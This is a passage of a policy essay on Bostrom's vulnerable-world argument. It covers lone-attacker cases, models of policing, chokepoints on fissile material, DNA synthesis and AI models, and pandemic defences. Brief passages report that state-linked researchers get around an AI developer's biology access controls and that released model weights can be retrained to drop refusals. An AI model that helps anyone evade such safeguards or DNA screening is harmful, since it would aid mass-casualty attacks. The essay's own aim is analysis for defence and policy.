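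The Cold War arms race, Bostrom's main example of states failing to cooperate, is also an imperfect guide to stopping lone individuals. Each superpower feared that disarming would leave it vulnerable to the other. A state that arrests people making biological weapons within its borders gives its rivals no such advantage, so it can start without waiting for them. It is harder to judge how well a willing state can do this, but several attacks inside capable states offer some evidence.

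### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores to two American senators and several news organizations. The US Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) reports that at least 22 people caught anthrax and five of them died. About 10,000 others took antibiotics as a precaution, and one contaminated mail centre stayed closed for more than three years. The sender mailed the senators' letters between 6 and 9 October, after officials had announced the first diagnosis in Florida.

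The FBI and postal inspectors worked on the 2001 anthrax letters case for seven years, examined more than 1,000 possible suspects and interviewed over 10,000 witnesses on six continents. At first they did not know whether a foreign state, a terrorist group or one person was responsible. In 2007 they traced the spores to a flask that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's research institute for infectious diseases, had created and maintained. They concluded that he had acted alone. He killed himself in July 2008, while prosecutors were preparing to seek charges, so no court tested the evidence against him.

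Scientists later questioned part of that evidence. The National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011) reports that a review panel agreed the letters contained the Ames strain of anthrax, but found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. According to the Associated Press (2011), the panel judged the science consistent with the FBI's conclusion "but not as definitive as stated". The US Department of Justice replied that it had identified Ivins from the whole investigation, which included a large body of ordinary police evidence that the panel had not reviewed.

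People still dispute who sent the 2001 anthrax letters and which flask the spores came from, but there is little doubt that the anthrax came from a laboratory. It was the Ames strain, which scientists isolated in Texas in 1981 and which nobody has recorded in a natural outbreak since. If the FBI was right, the attacker worked for the government he attacked, handled anthrax as part of his job and needed no safe haven abroad. A world government with its own laboratories would also have employed people with that access.

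The motive the Department gives is also ordinary. The Department describes a man whose mental health was worsening, whose life's work seemed likely to fail, and who faced public criticism and felt abandoned in his personal life. Nothing in this suggests that he wanted to destroy civilization, so a government that screened its scientists for apocalyptic beliefs would probably have passed him.

Even with all that effort, investigators became interested in an innocent man, Steven Hatfill, who had worked at the same institute. Their interest was widely known by August 2002. They ruled him out only after the genetic work showed that the sender had used spores kept in rooms Hatfill had never had access to.

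Since 2001, American institutions that hold dangerous pathogens have had to assess employees with access to them, and federal agencies also vet those employees. A world authority could make every laboratory do the same. But Ivins worked in one of the places where checks should have been easiest, so extending the rules worldwide would not eliminate the danger that trusted staff pose.

### Breivik and the Polish chemicals

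Norway in 2011 resembled Bostrom's delinquent state in some ways. It was rich, well run and proud of its openness. On 22 July, Anders Behring Breivik set off a car bomb outside government offices in Oslo and then shot people at a youth camp on the island of Utøya. The two attacks killed 77 people.

Norway had received a warning about Breivik through cooperation with other countries. Fox News reported that his name had come up in Global Shield, an American-led programme against the trade in bomb-making chemicals, after he tried to buy from a Polish firm. In March, four months before the attacks, Norwegian customs passed the information to the security police (PST). CP24, a Canadian news channel, reported that he was on a list with more than 60 other people. PST decided that the purchase was legal and that it knew too little to investigate further.

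Checking some 60 people is a small job compared with following up the millions of false alarms that screening everyone would produce. It looks smaller in hindsight, though, because PST did not know that this list contained a mass murderer, and other lists presumably contained none.

Sources disagree about how much the missed tip mattered. NewsInEnglish.no's *Attacks could have been prevented* (2011) describes a confidential American customs report, which suggested that better coordination between Norway's police and customs could have stopped the attacks. Norway's official inquiry, the 22 July Commission, concluded in its *Introduction with conclusions* that PST could have become aware of Breivik beforehand, but that there were no grounds for saying that it could and should have averted the attacks. The commission's conclusion deserves more weight because the commission had a year and access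 to every document it asked for, while the American customs service was judging a programme that its own government had started.

The Commission was much harsher about what happened inside Norway. In 2004 the government had decided to protect the building against attack, yet seven years later Breivik could still park a car bomb near the entrance. A lack of money did not cause the delay. The police could have stopped him sooner on Utøya, but they had trouble communicating and units missed each other on the way. The tip customs sent PST included concerns from the post office and the civil protection agency, but PST did not see that they were connected.

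Most of the failures came from poor leadership, weak coordination and decisions that nobody carried out. The Commission found that the conflict between surveillance and freedom, on which it had expected to spend much of its time, had not decided the outcome, because PST's rules already allowed it to record the tip. Some laws did get in the way. For example, PST could place a listening device on weaker suspicion than a customs officer needed to tell PST about a disturbing item in somebody's luggage.

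This counts against the case for replacing independent states, because the information crossed several borders and reached the right agency, where it went no further. A world government would have needed a similar office to read the same list, and would have done better only if that office had worked better. Bostrom could reply that Norway was policing to an ordinary standard, far below what a germ capable of mass killing would require. The Commission would not have wanted the higher standard, because it judged that trying to remove every risk of terrorism would harm democracy too much. That view is reasonable when the worst attack kills 77 people, but far harder to defend if an attack could kill a billion.

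### Lone attackers in China

Closer surveillance may help a state prevent violence, but it does not stop every lone attacker. KION, an American television station, reports that China has one of the world's lowest rates of violent crime, partly because of strict gun control and powerful mass surveillance. Yet several men attacked strangers there in 2024. In Zhuhai, a 62-year-old man angry about his divorce settlement drove into people exercising at a sports complex and killed 35, in what DW, the German broadcaster, describes as China's deadliest mass killing since 2014. Days later, a student who had failed his exams killed eight people with a knife at a college in Yixing, according to ABC News' *A surge in mass attacks has killed dozens in China*.

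The Standard's *China battles rare wave of violent crime as economic woes bite* reports that earlier that year a man killed at least 21 people in Shandong with a knife and a gun, and another killed eight with a car in Changsha after a property dispute. A knife attack in a Shanghai supermarket killed three. Such attacks still occur, and AsiaOne's *Masked man attacks shoppers in Guangzhou mall, stabs woman in face* (2026) reports the arrest of a man after an attack in September.

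These five attacks in 2024 killed at least 75 people, or about one in every 19 million people in China. American mass public shootings killed 36 people in 2025, or about one in every nine million. The comparison is rough, because the American count leaves out attacks with cars and the Chinese list is certainly incomplete. DW notes that videos of the Zhuhai attack disappeared from the internet, apparently removed by censors. The attacks show that neither surveillance nor gun control comes close to stopping everyone, but they do not show that these measures are useless, since China's record still looks fairly good for a bad year.

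Car attacks are also a poor test of preventive policing, because an angry man with a car needs no preparation that a camera could detect. Bombings are a better test because they take preparation. In 2001, before China had built its present surveillance system, one man killed 108 people with bombs in the city of Shijiazhuang. The Standard's *Before Zhuhai attack previous mass killings in China* describes a man in Liuzhou who in 2015 sent more than a dozen parcel bombs to shopping malls, hospitals and government offices, killing 10 people and injuring 51. The authorities did not stop him, although he had to make or obtain the bombs, pack them and get them delivered. Nobody knows how many other bombers the Chinese police have caught early, so we can't tell what share they stop. But these men used ordinary explosives, and if the weapon had been a doomsday germ, a single failure to stop an attacker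 would have been enough to cause a catastrophe.

### Whether a world police force would be better than average

A world government would take over police forces of very different quality, and the risk would depend heavily on which of them it came to resemble. Suppose half the world's attackers live in states that catch 99 per cent of them and half in states that catch 90 per cent. The yearly risk is 36 per cent. If a world government policed everywhere at the average of the two, 94.5 per cent, the risk would still be 36 per cent, because it would miss as many attackers as before. If it policed everywhere as well as the better states do, the risk would fall to 8 per cent.

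A world government of only average quality would reduce the risk if attackers moved to states with weaker policing. If half of the attackers in the better-policed states did so, the risk in the divided world would rise to 47 per cent, and such a government would bring it back to 36 per cent. A world government that replaced a hundred states, one of them completely lax, would have to catch 98 per cent of attackers to be an improvement if attackers stayed where they were, but only 88 per cent if a tenth of them could move.

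A large force would plausibly do better than the average because it could keep one register of suspects, send its best investigators anywhere, and use money from rich regions to pay for policing in poor ones. A later review of PST, Norway's police security service, gives some support for concentrating skill. According to NewsInEnglish.no, the review found that PST's budget was at least as large as those of its Nordic counterparts and recommended reducing its 26 offices outside Oslo to eight or ten. But the review concerned merging small offices in a country of about five million people who shared a language and a legal system, so it is weak evidence about merging the police forces of India, Brazil and France.

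Bostrom gives reasons to think one government might do worse. He warns that a world government would be further removed from the people it governs, and so might be more prone to slow, rigid bureaucracy and to drifting away from the public interest. In a footnote, he adds that global coordination might make very effective national policing less likely. He doesn't explain how, but if every country had to agree on a single surveillance law, the most reluctant ones might bargain the standard down for everybody.

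A single government would also lose outside observers. An American-led programme noticed Breivik's purchase before the Norwegian security police took an interest in him. States watch one another's territory because they do not trust one another, and they sometimes notice what the local police have missed. A world government could create competing agencies, but they would all answer to the same leaders.

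### Rebels and insiders

Many people would object to losing their country's independence, and some would fight. In the model, where one of the hundred states is lax, replacing them all with a world government would halve the expected number of successful attacks if attackers stayed put. Resentment would cancel this benefit if it doubled the number of attackers. If attackers could move to the lax state, the benefit would be larger, and their number would have to rise about twelvefold to cancel it.

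These figures assume that the world government's police would keep catching 99 per cent, which is generous. Ordinary people and informants supply much of what police know about plots, and people who regard the police as foreign occupiers are less likely to talk to them. An armed revolt would be worse. If rebels held a region with 1 per cent of the world's population, and the police could catch nobody there, the world would again have a lax jurisdiction, and its population would be hostile.

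A world government could also remove some reasons for violence, since Bostrom suggests that it might prevent wars and calm nationalistic hatreds. Whether it would remove more grievances than it created probably depends on how it came to power. Peoples who had joined voluntarily over several generations would have less to avenge than peoples who had lost a war. Bostrom's argument allows for either route, since it does not require the authority to be legitimate.

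Better policing of the public does not restrain insiders, the people who hold the weapons or run the police. A single government would have an advantage here because it would have fewer arsenals. Suppose one national leader in a thousand would start a nuclear war without good reason. With nine nuclear states, the chance that at least one has such a leader is about 0.9 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent for a single government. A world without rival states would also have less need for laboratories that prepare for biological war, so fewer people would have the kind of access Ivins had.

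Counting only leaders understates the danger, however. Bostrom cites former American war planner Daniel Ellsberg's claim that for much of the Cold War, the authority to launch nuclear weapons reached several levels down the chain of command. In principle, requiring several officials to agree greatly reduces the risk. If three of five had to consent, and each had an independent one in a thousand chance of being willing, the chance of a launch would fall to about one in 100 million. But real officials' decisions are not independent, because leaders choose people who are loyal to them. The Soviet plotters who held the nuclear briefcases in 1991 already knew the people whose agreement they needed.

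Surveillance staff pose a similar risk. By the earlier rough estimate, a worldwide system might need some 170,000 officers on duty each day to review alarms. If one person in a million would use a doomsday weapon, there is a 16 per cent chance that at least one of those officers would. Dividing the work among a hundred states would leave that chance unchanged but limit how much of the system one officer could reach. Somebody who secretly disabled a worldwide system for a month would let about 0.7 attackers go undetected on average, creating a 50 per cent chance of disaster, compared with less than 1 per cent if they disabled the system in only one of the hundred states. Division protects less against an officer who is also the attacker, because that person has to deceive only nearby colleagues.

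### Common standards without a common government

Some arrangements fall between a single world government and many unrelated states. States can agree on rules but enforce them separately, or a world authority could compel states to police their people without having its own police.

| Arrangement | Who sets the rules | Who does the policing | What happens if a state refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate policies | Each state | Each state | Others can complain |
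| Common standards | States together | Each state | Others can inspect, restrict travel and trade, or impose penalties |
| Authority over states | World authority | Each state | The authority compels it |
| World police | World authority | World police | No state is in a position to refuse |

Bostrom's argument requires an authority over states but not a world police force. For anyone who doubts that such an authority is wise or possible, the practical question is how much of its benefit states could get from common standards.

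In the model, agreements between states provide most of the benefit of a single government. The lax state that catches nobody, and attracts a tenth of the attackers from elsewhere, produces a yearly risk of 62 per cent. If an agreement led that state to catch 90 per cent of attackers, still well below the 99 per cent caught by other states, the risk would fall to 15 per cent even if just as many attackers went there. Bringing the worst police forces up to a minimum standard reduces the risk far more than improving the best. If the other states raised their own rate from 99 to 99.9 per cent and the lax state stayed the same, the risk would fall only to about 59 per cent.

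The European Union has one regulation on chemicals that people can turn into explosives, but member states enforce it, not a European police force. The European Commission lists each state's national authority and its contact point for reports of suspicious purchases, disappearances and thefts. National laws put the rules into practice, and Sweden's, for example, requires licences for four substances. UN Security Council Resolution 1540 places similar duties on all states for weapons of mass destruction, but the means of enforcing it are much weaker.

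Shared rules can still be enforced unevenly. *EU customs controls fail to keep pace with e-commerce surge, report shows* (Pandiello, 2026) describes wide differences between the national authorities that check imported goods for safety. Goods move freely once inside the single market, so importers can exploit the weakest authority much as an attacker could exploit the state with the weakest controls. More than half the toys and small electronics checked in one operation broke the rules. Inspectors probably chose suspicious products, so the share among all imports may be lower, but the failure is still serious for a union whose members share courts and have worked together for decades. Poorer states with less trust in one another would probably do worse.

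States can also protect themselves from one that refuses to join. They could question people with laboratory training who travel there, or stop selling it certain equipment. Catching half of the attackers who tried to move to the lax state would cut the yearly risk in the model from 62 to 43 per cent. But other states could do nothing about attackers who already lived there, and closing the border to people would not reliably keep out a contagious germ. An authority over states therefore has its clearest advantage when a state is determined to hold out.

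Any agreement or world authority would need a standard that inspectors could check. Inspectors can find out whether a laboratory vets its staff, whether a company screens its customers, and whether a security service opens a file when customs officers send it a name, but nobody can certify that a police force catches 99 per cent of attackers, because nobody knows how many it has missed.

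## Controlling materials and suppliers instead of people

Preventive policing has to look for attackers among the whole population, and one state that fails to look can expose the rest. If a weapon required something attackers could not make, states could avoid both problems by monitoring the few places that made it instead of the whole population. A state that made none of it could police its people loosely without adding much to the danger, so only the supplier states would have to agree to the monitoring.

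### What makes a chokepoint

Restricting an input works only if it is a chokepoint, meaning that attackers need it and few parties control it. Suppliers must also be able to see when the input is being diverted from lawful to unlawful use, or they will not know when to refuse a customer or call the police. Finally, substitutes must be slow to appear, because a new way of making the input can undo decades of agreements.

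Suppose a share *s* of all attackers can get around the controls altogether, and the controls catch a share *d* of the rest, who need the input. The controls then stop *d*(1 − *s*) of all attackers. If *d* is 99 per cent and *s* is 20 per cent, they stop 79 per cent. Perfect detection would raise that only to 80 per cent, but halving *s* would raise it to 89 per cent.

The table gives rough judgements for three inputs, with AI models divided by how people get access to them.

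| Input | Indispensable? | Few makers? | Diversion visible? | Substitutes slow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fissile material | Yes | Yes, nearly all under state control | Mostly, at declared plants | Yes, so far |
| Synthetic DNA | For some engineered germs | Many firms, a few of them large | Sometimes | No |
| AI models run by their developers | No, but useful | Yes, for the best models | Partly | No, a matter of months |
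| AI models anyone can download | No, but useful | No, because anyone can copy them | No | Does not apply |

### Fissile material

Uranium is common, but less than 1 per cent of natural uranium is the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. A bomb needs either uranium with a far higher share of that isotope or plutonium, which forms in reactors. Enrichment plants and reactors are expensive and hard to hide, and fewer than 20 countries enrich uranium.

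Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, states without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Its inspectors check the accounts, measure samples, and install seals and cameras. They treat 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, as roughly enough for a first bomb. They aim to detect the loss of that much within about a month if the material could go straight into a weapon.

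Measurement alone cannot always show whether enough plutonium for a bomb is missing. If a large plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and inspectors can measure the flow to within 1 per cent, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs. Inspectors therefore also need cameras and seals.

Export controls cover the equipment. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main nuclear exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members, now 48 governments, agree on which goods need a licence and what promises a buyer must make.

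These controls have worked much better against private groups than against governments. As Bostrom notes, nobody believes a non-state group has ever possessed a nuclear weapon. But India, Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea have all built nuclear weapons since the treaty came into force, although South Africa later dismantled its weapons. Iraq ran a secret programme in the 1980s while inspectors visited its declared sites, which led the IAEA to seek wider rights of access. After Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, inspectors could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade.

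Still, fewer countries have nuclear weapons than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, and today nine do. Controls on materials and suppliers are only part of the reason, since alliances, cost and public opinion also kept countries from building bombs.

Most of the world's highly enriched uranium belongs to states with nuclear weapons, which do not have to let inspectors count it, so its safety depends on each state's own guards. In 1994 police in Prague seized 2.7 kilograms that had been stolen from Russia, about a tenth of what the IAEA considers enough for a bomb. Inspections in other countries could not have prevented that theft.

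### A duty on every state

In the 1980s and 1990s the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan built a network that sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The network bought parts from firms in several countries and had some made at a factory in Malaysia, where export controls were weak. Its discovery was one reason the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540 in April 2004.

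The resolution requires every state to ban private groups from making, possessing or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also account for related materials, guard them and control their export. Treaties normally bind only the states that join them, but the Council adopted the resolution under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which made it binding on all UN members. Some governments complained that the Council's 15 members were legislating for the whole world. The resolution is probably the closest states have come, without a world government, to accepting the common duty Bostrom wants.

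By 2022, 185 of the UN's 193 members had sent the Council's committee at least one report on what they had done, but a report is weak evidence of control. States have found it easier to pass laws against possessing the weapons than to secure materials and check exports, and controls on biological materials are among the least developed. The committee has a small staff and offers help to states that lack money or expertise, but it does not prosecute violations. The Council could punish a state that refused to comply, but any of its five permanent members could veto the punishment.

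Uneven compliance leaves a much larger gap in controls on biological materials than in controls on fissile material. Most states have no fissile material to lose, but hospitals, universities and companies almost everywhere hold biological materials. The resolution also lets each state decide which controls are appropriate, and few governments have applied it to companies that sell DNA.

### How DNA suppliers screen orders

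To order synthetic DNA, a customer sends the supplier a sequence. Software compares it with a list of "sequences of concern", stretches of genetic material linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. If it finds a match, a specialist considers whether the match is meaningful and whether the customer has a good reason to want the sequence. The supplier can then fill the order, refuse it or report it. Checking the customer's identity matters as much as checking the sequence, because vaccine researchers order some of the same sequences an attacker would want.

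Two events helped persuade the DNA synthesis industry to adopt screening. Scientists reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus from synthetic DNA, and in 2006 someone bought a fragment of smallpox DNA from a company that had not vetted the buyer properly. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) describes how large suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on common checks, partly to stop customers from shopping around for a lenient seller. Its members include the Chinese companies BGI and Tsingke, although China has no national screening policy. Smaller suppliers still screened inconsistently in 2024.

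An international technical standard followed in 2024, but *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* notes that no country is obliged to adopt it. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* concludes that the scrutiny an order receives can depend less on its risk than on where the customer places it. Lax suppliers therefore pose much the same problem as lax states.

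### The law in late 2026

The United States adopted its strictest DNA screening rules so far on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone receiving federal money for life sciences will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the chemical "letters" of DNA, using software that a federal standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has verified. They also have to check who their customers are, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against a whole institution. The policy takes full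 effect in October 2027.

The policy's weakness is that it applies only to people with federal funding. About a quarter of American research on human pathogens has none, according to an estimate in *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. That figure understates the gap, because a lone attacker is unlikely to be using a federal grant. The policy would affect such a person mainly if suppliers that screened their federally funded customers chose to screen everyone else too. Many may do so for convenience, but the policy doesn't require it, and a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening.

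Two bills in Congress would close this gap. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) would make the Commerce Department issue binding rules, and the House has a similar bill. The bills have unusually broad support. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) presents an open letter signed by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and by leaders of American DNA companies. The signatories have their own interests in mandatory screening, because DNA companies that already screen would no longer have to compete with cheaper firms that do not, and AI companies have less to fear from a dangerous answer from their models if a DNA company refuses to supply the DNA.

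A Council of the EU document describes national screening rules as "divergent or absent". In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a law that would require every business making or selling synthetic DNA in the EU to screen. Member states would audit the companies and could fine them up to 5 per cent of their worldwide annual revenue. But health ministers did not debate the proposal until June 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive*, and Mehta and Hopkins expect adoption in 2027.

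The United Kingdom has had detailed screening guidance since October 2024, but it is voluntary. According to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, it recommends that suppliers verify the customer's identity for every order and have customers update their information every 18 months. The guidance also covers companies that make benchtop synthesizers.

A country's laws can influence companies outside its borders. American buyers account for 30 to 40 per cent of the world's purchases of synthetic DNA, so foreign companies have a strong reason to meet American standards. Mehta and Hopkins think American rules could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of all orders worldwide. This assumes that companies apply the same checks to customers in every country. It also depends on a rule for the whole American market, which Congress has not passed.

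### Suppliers that do not screen, and machines that need no supplier

*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the non-profit Sentinel Bio's goals for 2030. More than 80 per cent of suppliers would screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent would recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80 per cent screened and nine in ten of those did it well, an attacker who chose a supplier at random would be caught 72 per cent of the time. An attacker who knew which suppliers did not screen would never be caught, so Sentinel also wants companies and governments to avoid revealing gaps in screening.

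Benchtop synthesizers are a harder problem, because they let a laboratory make DNA without ordering it from anyone. Bostrom would prefer that people could not buy such machines, and that a few closely monitored companies made DNA for everybody. The American policy is milder and requires federally funded buyers to choose machines that run only jobs a verified screener has authorized, with limited exceptions for working offline.

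The rule applies only to new machines. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of an article in *Science*, reports that Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University warned about the many machines already in use. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy these back but does not require it. Gronvall adds that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without synthesizing it from scratch. Drew Endy of Stanford University considers the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubts that NIST will get enough money to do its part.

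Technical progress is also weakening the chokepoint. Monrad and colleagues write that scientists have become better at building long sequences from short ones, so checking only gene-length orders is no longer enough. AI tools can also design sequences that existing software may fail to recognize, which makes any fixed list less useful. Monrad and colleagues expect better software to help, but they acknowledge that screening could become less robust than they had hoped. This admission is somewhat more credible because Sentinel has spent years promoting screening.

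Their response is to add more chokepoints, including companies that do laboratory work for hire, automated laboratories, and suppliers of live pathogens. If an attacker had to pass three independent checks that each caught 72 per cent of attackers, about 98 per cent would be caught. Of the 8,000 willing people that Bostrom's guess implies, about 180 would still get through. They would then have to do the laboratory work and spread the result, so these controls could greatly reduce the danger even if they were far less reliable than Bostrom requires the police to be. In practice the gain would be smaller, because someone with a convincing cover story could use it at every check.

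### Access to AI models

A company that runs an AI model on its own computers can refuse requests, check users' identities and close their accounts. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) reports that Anthropic does not offer general access to the research biology abilities of its most capable model. These controls resemble customer screening by DNA suppliers and have the same difficulty, because a legitimate scientist and an attacker may ask the same question.

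*How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) quotes Anthropic's conclusion that researchers linked to "state actors of concern" routinely get around its access controls. Two of the five cases of worrying biological work that the company disclosed in September 2026 involved experiments to enhance dangerous viruses. Anthropic thinks it will have to rely on information about users' accounts and institutions to tell who is legitimate. A government can give its scientists a convincing institutional affiliation, which a lone attacker usually lacks, so these checks should work best against lone attackers, the people Bostrom worries about most.

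An AI model also isn't essential, since a few beginners in the Active Site trial completed the core laboratory tasks with only the internet. Controls on access to AI models can stop AI from adding to the danger, but they do not remove the existing danger.

None of these controls works after a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model behaves. The developer cannot monitor or recall the copies, and users can retrain them to answer questions the original was built to refuse.

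The last chance for control therefore comes before release. A developer can test the model for dangerous skills, leave certain data out of its training, or decide not to publish it. The best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so all the leading developers would have to take such precautions. A single lax developer could make a dangerous skill available everywhere, like the single lax state in Bostrom's argument. Governments could try to control the advanced chips needed for training, which only a few firms can make. But running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it, so these controls might delay new models without stopping people from using those already released.

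Specialized biological tools and data raise the same problem. Steph Guerra, who led RAND's report on AI-aided biological attacks, told Owens that drug companies already restrict access to much of what they produce, and that openly available tools and data worry her more. She would let only legitimate scientists access the data most open to misuse. This would slow some research and would work only for unpublished data.

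### When the ingredients are everywhere

Bostrom accepts that restricting materials works very well against some threats, but not when too many parts of the economy need the ingredients, or when they are already everywhere before anyone discovers the danger. A government can still license a chemical that farmers need, at some cost, as European countries do with substances that people can turn into explosives. It could not license the glass and metal used in "easy nukes".

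Nuclear weapons are clearly not in that position today, but their chokepoint is the process of producing fissile material, and a discovery could make that easier. Bostrom would discourage research on enriching uranium with lasers, because a smaller plant that used less energy would be easier to hide, and slightly cheaper nuclear power would not outweigh that risk. If such research succeeded, controls on fissile material could weaken even if every state kept its promises.

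Bostrom's objection is correct about cars, knives and many poisons, which are already widely available. But one attacker can kill only a small fraction of humanity with them, so they do not bring the world near his threshold.

Engineered pathogens are difficult to control through suppliers because ordinary laboratory equipment is widespread and many dangerous germs occur in nature or in laboratory collections. Controlling synthetic DNA is still useful for germs that nobody can find in nature, such as smallpox. The World Health Organization allows only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, to keep the smallpox virus. Guarding two laboratories is much easier than watching eight billion people, but it gives little protection if somebody can rebuild the virus from its published sequence. Protection then depends on the companies that sell DNA, and would weaken further if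 unrestricted benchtop DNA synthesizers became common.

Cyberattacks come closest to the situation Bostrom describes. An attacker needs a computer, an internet connection and perhaps a downloaded AI model, and no government could now take these out of circulation. Nobody has shown that a lone attacker could use them to devastate civilization in Bostrom's sense. But if someone found a way, governments could not prevent an attack by controlling suppliers. They would have to repair the vulnerable systems or find the attacker in time.

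## Whether defensive technology can remove the danger

Repairing a weak point has an advantage over policing and supplier controls because nobody has to find the attacker. A vaccine protects people from a germ whether it came from a terrorist or a bat. With enough protection of this kind, the world could keep its many governments, and they could operate without monitoring most people.

### Inventing the protection first

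A more drastic way to avoid dangerous inventions would be to stop inventing. Bostrom rejects this as a general policy. He counts scientific ideas, institutions and ideologies as technology, so a complete stop would require people everywhere to give up almost all inventive activity. He also argues that permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe, because humanity would lose most of the good it might still achieve.

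Bostrom prefers differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. This could help even if people eventually invent everything possible, because the order still matters. A vaccine developed before a germ escapes can prevent a pandemic instead of helping only those who survive its first two years. Where protection can't come first, a shorter delay at least gives attackers less time before it arrives.

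In the easy cases, Bostrom would speed up the monitoring of disease outbreaks and the detection of secret weapons programmes, and he would avoid methods of altering the climate that one person could use alone. Other technologies can both protect and harm. DNA synthesis machines help people make vaccines as well as dangerous germs, and he advises thinking twice before accelerating them. He expects the principle to gain time, but not to provide a lasting answer to a danger where protection stays much harder than destruction however far technology advances.

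Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a related approach in *My techno-optimism* (2023) called d/acc, short for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. It covers defence against physical attack, disease, hacking and misinformation. In a follow-up essay, *d/acc* (2025), he writes that defensive technology should keep people safe without assuming that "the good guys" are in charge. He gives Bostrom's freedom tag as an example of the centralized approach he opposes, and objects that central authorities are often a source of danger themselves.

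Buterin also thinks that defence and decentralization support each other. When defence is easy, small free communities can survive beside stronger neighbours, as Switzerland has, but he expects conflict and then rule by the strongest when it is hard. On this view, Bostrom's case for central authority depends on technologies that favour attack, and the best reply is to develop technologies that favour defence.

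### Less dependence on the neighbours

Protection can be added to the earlier model of attackers and police. In that model, the yearly risk of disaster is 8 per cent if police everywhere catch 99 per cent of attackers. The risk is the same if police catch only 90 per cent but health measures contain nine in ten of the outbreaks that follow. In the scenario where a lax state draws a tenth of the attackers from elsewhere, the same health measures would reduce the risk from 62 to 9 per cent. An agreement that made the lax state catch 90 per cent of attackers would reduce it only to 15 per cent and, unlike the health measures, would require that state's consent.

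These figures are based on the assumption that the defences fail at random. An attacker who studied the defences might choose a germ that gets past them, and it would then do so in every country with the same equipment.

A single country can also protect itself while others fail. The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people each case infects. If a country keeps R below one, each infected traveller who arrives leads on average to 1/(1 − R) cases, counting the traveller. With R at 0.8, a thousand infected arrivals produce about 5,000 cases. With R at 1.2, one arrival can start an epidemic. Neighbours' failures therefore still add cases in a country that keeps R below one, but the number is limited and they do not start a self-sustaining epidemic there.

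In 2020, New Zealand stopped COVID-19 from spreading within the country and recorded 25 deaths from it. But New Zealand is a remote group of islands, and it relied on a strict lockdown and a nearly closed border. Defensive technology would have to achieve as much in countries with long land borders, while imposing only burdens people could bear for years.

### Stopping a pandemic

An outbreak shrinks when each case infects fewer than one other person on average, so measures have to cut transmission by more than 1 − 1/R, where R is the number each case would otherwise infect. That is 67 per cent for a pathogen with an R of 3 and 83 per cent for one with an R of 6. Falling slightly short can lead to many more cases, because the shortfall compounds with each round of infection. The table starts with 100 cases and shows the number of new infections in the tenth round. It ignores growing immunity,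 so the largest figures are too high.

| Cut in transmission | Reproduction number 3 | Reproduction number 6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.9 million | 6 billion |
| 60% | 619 | 634,000 |
| 80% | Fewer than 1 | 619 |
| 90% | Fewer than 1 | Fewer than 1 |

No single measure has to stop an outbreak on its own. If cleaner air, masks and isolation each halved transmission independently, together they would cut it by 87.5 per cent, enough to shrink even an outbreak with a reproduction number of 6. In practice their effects would overlap, since people who refuse to wear masks may also refuse to stay at home.

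Health workers ended the 2003 SARS outbreak without a vaccine by isolating patients and quarantining their contacts. SARS had a reproduction number of about 3, and these measures cut transmission enough to stop it after about 8,100 cases and 774 deaths. They worked largely because people with SARS were most infectious once they were visibly ill. COVID-19 also spreads before symptoms appear, and the same methods failed to stop it in most countries.

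In *d/acc*, Buterin imagines an outbreak in a better-equipped world in 2042. Pocket devices detect a new virus in the air, and 60 per cent of people put on a mask when the device beeps and stay at home if they test positive. The outbreak disappears within two months. If people mix at random, the 60 per cent can cut transmission by at most 60 per cent, even if they neither catch nor pass on the virus. That is too little to stop a virus with a reproduction number of 3. Air filters in buildings, which Buterin assumes are already widespread, would first have to bring the number below 2.5. For a virus that started at 6, they would need to remove 58 per cent of transmission.

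If cases double every three days, detecting an outbreak nine days sooner leaves an eighth as many cases to deal with. In 2022, British scientists found poliovirus in London's sewage before any resident was known to be paralysed, and the health service offered children in the city an extra vaccine dose. The scientists knew which virus to look for. To find an unknown one, laboratories have to sequence everything in a sample and pick out any genetic material that does not belong, which costs more and works only once enough people are infected. The steep fall in the price of reading DNA helps this kind of defence more than it helps attackers, who need to make DNA rather than read it.

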